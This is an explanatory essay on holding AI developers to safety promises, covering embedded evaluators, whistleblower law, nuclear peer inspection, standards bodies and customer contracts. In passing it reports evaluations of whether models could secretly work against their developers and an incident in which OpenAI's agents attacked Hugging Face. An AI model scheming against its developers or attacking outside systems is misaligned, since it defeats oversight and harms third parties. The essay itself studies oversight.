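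Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-level access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

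A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. OpenAI said the agreements also support its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes many of the terms, which are narrower than Anthropic's terms with METR.

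| Evaluator and host | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Its findings without approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, over four months | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
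| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, over six weeks | Nothing about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers | Lessons and findings as the work progresses |

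If Anthropic's board changed its safety policy without consulting the trustees as promised, METR could probably report the breach. METR's task includes examining the company's practices, employees could tell METR what happened, and Anthropic could not veto the finding. Anthropic could withhold its lawyers' advice about the change, but METR would hardly need that to establish whether anyone had consulted the trustees.

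The same discovery at OpenAI would be much harder to publish. Zvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. If an engineer told Apollo that management had released a model without waiting for the SSC, the subject would fall outside the claims Apollo agreed to examine. If OpenAI had not approved the engineer as a contact, Apollo would have to involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers might not learn what OpenAI refused to confirm.

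Transluce may come closer in early 2027, when it and OpenAI intend to carry out a second assessment lasting about eight weeks. Transluce would learn how test results affect decisions to release models, which should at least show whether the people making those decisions read the results first.

OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Its evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The terms are also better than in June 2026, when METR (2026) noted that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's report on the model GPT-5.6 Sol. But evaluators still see much less than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (republished by Boise State Public Radio) that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages. Altman's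 pledge about outsiders was itself voluntary, and the evaluators it was meant to benefit still had to bargain for access.

### Who can afford to annoy the developer

Developers choose their evaluators, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful. Anthropic's post says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it. METR's policy has been to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, apart from free use of their models, which makes it easier for METR to publish unwelcome findings. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has a large business partnership with Anthropic. Zvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, another evaluator, for more than $5 billion, and he thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like ordinary contract work.

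OpenAI can also drop an evaluator it dislikes without dismissing it, by letting a six-week engagement end and not arranging another. An agreement can reduce this problem by letting the evaluator, if the work stops early, publish its findings so far and explain why the work stopped. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, since a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave, and the agency that sends them can punish the bank.

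Evaluators also need time. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. A breach of a promise to consult is easier to check than a model's motives, because comparing a few dates may be enough, but someone has to make that check part of the evaluators' assignment.

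Even a clear finding could come too late if publication is slow. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI published in September for outside assessors include time to fix problems before the findings appear. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it makes little sense for a skipped consultation, which the company can put right only by holding the model back while it consults. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate a concern. For a promise to consult, escalation matters more than the quarterly report. If METR learned that a developer was about to release a model that a testing institute had not seen, and could tell the institute the same day, the institute could still object in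 time.

An evaluator cannot make the developer act on its objections. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", such as a duty to fix the defects testers find.

### Employees

Employees often know about a breach before anyone else, since some of them work on the release or attend the meeting where an executive decides not to wait. They also have more to lose than an evaluator does. SB 53, the California law that makes developers follow their own safety frameworks, protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting, or stop them by contract, if they have reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

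- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.
- The developer has violated SB 53.

What an employee must show to report a broken promise to consult depends on where the developer made the promise. Breaking a promise in the safety framework violates SB 53, so an employee can report it without showing that the model is dangerous. Breaking a promise made only in a private agreement with an institute does not by itself violate SB 53, so the employee needs evidence of a catastrophic danger or of a false public statement that the law forbids. A skipped consultation may be poor evidence of danger, because the institute never got the chance to find any.

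The law also protects an employee's report only if it goes to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. CAISI should count as a federal authority because it is part of the Commerce Department. The UK AISI, METR, and newspapers do not. The law would therefore not protect an employee who emailed the UK AISI to say "they are about to release the model without you," even though the UK AISI is the body that most needs to know.

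Within those limits the protection is fairly strong. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. Other staff, such as a salesperson who learns that a customer got the model early, can use California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report a suspected violation of law to the government.

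Recent dismissals at OpenAI may discourage people from talking to evaluators. According to Zvi, the company fired three safety researchers who had worked closely with the Hugging Face investigators, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. Outsiders can't judge whether the company had good grounds. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators. An employee who read about his dismissal might reasonably check with a lawyer before telling Apollo anything, and the lawyer would find little in SB 53 to rely on.

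Federal law protects some people who report on AI companies, but no federal statute specifically covers reports of a broken promise to consult. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million, and companies may not use confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting it. These rules help if the developer misled investors. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. Congress does not appear to have passed it. The bill would not protect someone who reported only a broken voluntary promise, though an employee could argue that the promise had become unlawful deception.

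### Nuclear operators as each other's inspectors

Competitors can sometimes discipline a company that an outside body cannot. The best-known case is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American electricity companies founded in 1979, months after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The political scientist Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that they did so because the public did not distinguish between careful and careless operators, so another accident at any plant could have ruined them all.

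INPO has no legal power. About every two years, it sends a team to each plant, including specialists on loan from other plants, to grade how well the company runs it. The chief executives hear how their plants compare at an annual meeting, where an executive with a poor grade has to face peers whose business he is endangering. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the operators, also takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.

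Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania also shows the limits of peer pressure. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, had done too little about the problems. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president, Zack Pate, then sent the company a scathing letter that blamed its senior management, and the company's chairman and president soon left. The letter probably had so much effect because the plant was already closed and the company needed the regulator's consent to reopen it.

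INPO keeps its plant reports confidential so that operators will speak frankly. A public interest group sued for other safety reports that INPO had given the NRC, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could keep them secret. This secrecy may suit an inspector whose members fear one another, but it would work less well for AI, because an overseer that can't punish a developer depends heavily on publicity.

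The AI industry has some of the conditions that helped INPO. It has few leading developers, and only six companies signed the White House accord. One company's accident also harms the others to some extent. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic faced questions about its own tests, and the FTC's investigation covered both companies.

But AI developers have much more to gain from a rival's trouble. In the 1980s most American electricity companies had a monopoly in their own area, so one operator could teach another how to run a reactor without losing customers. A developer that pauses a release may lose customers to a competitor within days. Rivals also have commercial reasons to call a good model unsafe. Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, proposed in September that leading American and Chinese developers test each other's models before release. If such a group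 could delay a member's release, that member might well sue under antitrust law.

AI developers also have less money at stake in one another's safety than nuclear operators do. If an accident at any US reactor causes damages beyond the first layer of insurance, the law makes every reactor operator contribute, up to a limit that is now more than $150 million per reactor. No similar law applies to AI developers. Insurers could ask for proof of outside testing before they cover a developer, but they have no reason to inspect risks they exclude, and several asked American regulators in 2025 for permission to exclude AI risks from business policies, the Financial Times reported.

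The United States also has no AI regulator like the NRC. The European Commission can order a model off the European market, but no American agency has a general power to stop the release of a dangerous model. A peer group of AI developers could shame a member that skipped a consultation, as INPO shamed Philadelphia Electric. But the NRC had closed Philadelphia Electric's plant when INPO sent its letter, and the AI group would have no similar regulatory action to back up its criticism.

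### A standards body with legal power

Demis Hassabis proposed a different model in a July 2026 essay, a US-led standards body for AI similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American securities brokers. By September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report cited by Rubio-Licht.

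FINRA is a private organisation, but federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join it. A broker therefore can't resign to avoid an investigation and keep trading with the public. FINRA can demand documents and testimony from its members, fine them, and bar individuals from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of its rules and can review its penalties.

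A voluntary AI body would have none of this. If it advised against releasing a model, the developer could leave and release the model anyway. A new developer could decline to join at all. Congress could prevent both by making membership a condition of releasing the most capable models, but it would also need to give a government agency authority over the body. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the Commission had reviewed the decision. The court thought the Constitution probably did not allow a private body, acting alone, to put a firm out of business. A private AI body that could block releases without government review would face the same challenge.

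OpenAI supports a more limited proposal, the FRONTIER Act. This bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives would require leading developers to bring outside evaluators into their development processes, Rubio-Licht reports. That would stop a developer from ending outside evaluation altogether, but the developer might still be able to replace a particular evaluator.

American advertising has an intermediate arrangement that needs no new law. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) argues that accountability needs standards, independent evaluation and a way to check conduct against stated commitments. The organisation has an interest in this conclusion because it runs self-regulation programmes, but one of them supports its case. Its National Advertising Division reviews disputed advertisements, and if an advertiser refuses to take part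 or ignores the decision, the division can refer the case to the FTC. An AI standards body could do the same with a developer that advertised its membership while skipping the required consultations. The body would already have done much of the work of finding the breach, though the FTC would still have to decide to act.

### Customers who set terms

A large customer can turn a voluntary promise into a term of sale. For example, a hospital group could buy a model on the condition that an institute had tested it for 30 days, with the right to cancel and recover its fees if the institute had not. The group would have a contract to enforce, a measurable loss and a developer that wanted to keep its business. The contract could also require the developer to supply the dates needed to prove a breach.

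Governments already set conditions on the technology they buy. Companies that sell cloud services to US federal agencies generally need authorisation under a programme called FedRAMP, which requires an independent security assessment and regular checks afterwards. A company that refuses the assessment loses access to a very large customer. However, FedRAMP concerns the protection of government data, and a service can pass even if its model would help someone build a weapon. An executive order of July 2025 addressed the behaviour of models more directly, telling agencies to require in their contracts that large language models meet the administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor breached it, the vendor must pay to remove the model. An agency could write a similar clause about outside testing, but no published federal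 contract is known to require a developer to consult a testing institute before each release.

Such a clause would also give employees a strong financial reason to report a breach. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly deceives the US government to get paid can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Brian Markus, a former head of cyber security at the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, alleged in such a case that the company had misled the government about its compliance with the security rules in its contracts. The company settled for $9 million in 2022 without admitting liability, and Markus received $2.61 million. An AI employee could bring a similar case if a developer falsely certified that an institute had tested its model, provided the testing mattered to the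 government's decision to pay.

Individual private customers have less power, but regulators can make them ask for more. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to include inspection and audit rights in their contracts with technology suppliers that support critical functions. A bank that ran its fraud checks on an AI model could use those rights to ask how the developer had tested the latest version. The bank would probably care more about whether the model might fail than whether it might help someone make a virus. Most smaller customers accept the developer's standard terms, and many want the new model as soon as possible.

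Governments may also want the wrong things from a supplier. In early 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on keeping its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the department declared the company a supply chain risk. A customer with that much power could require a developer to consult a testing institute, but it could also insist on getting the model before the institute had finished its tests.
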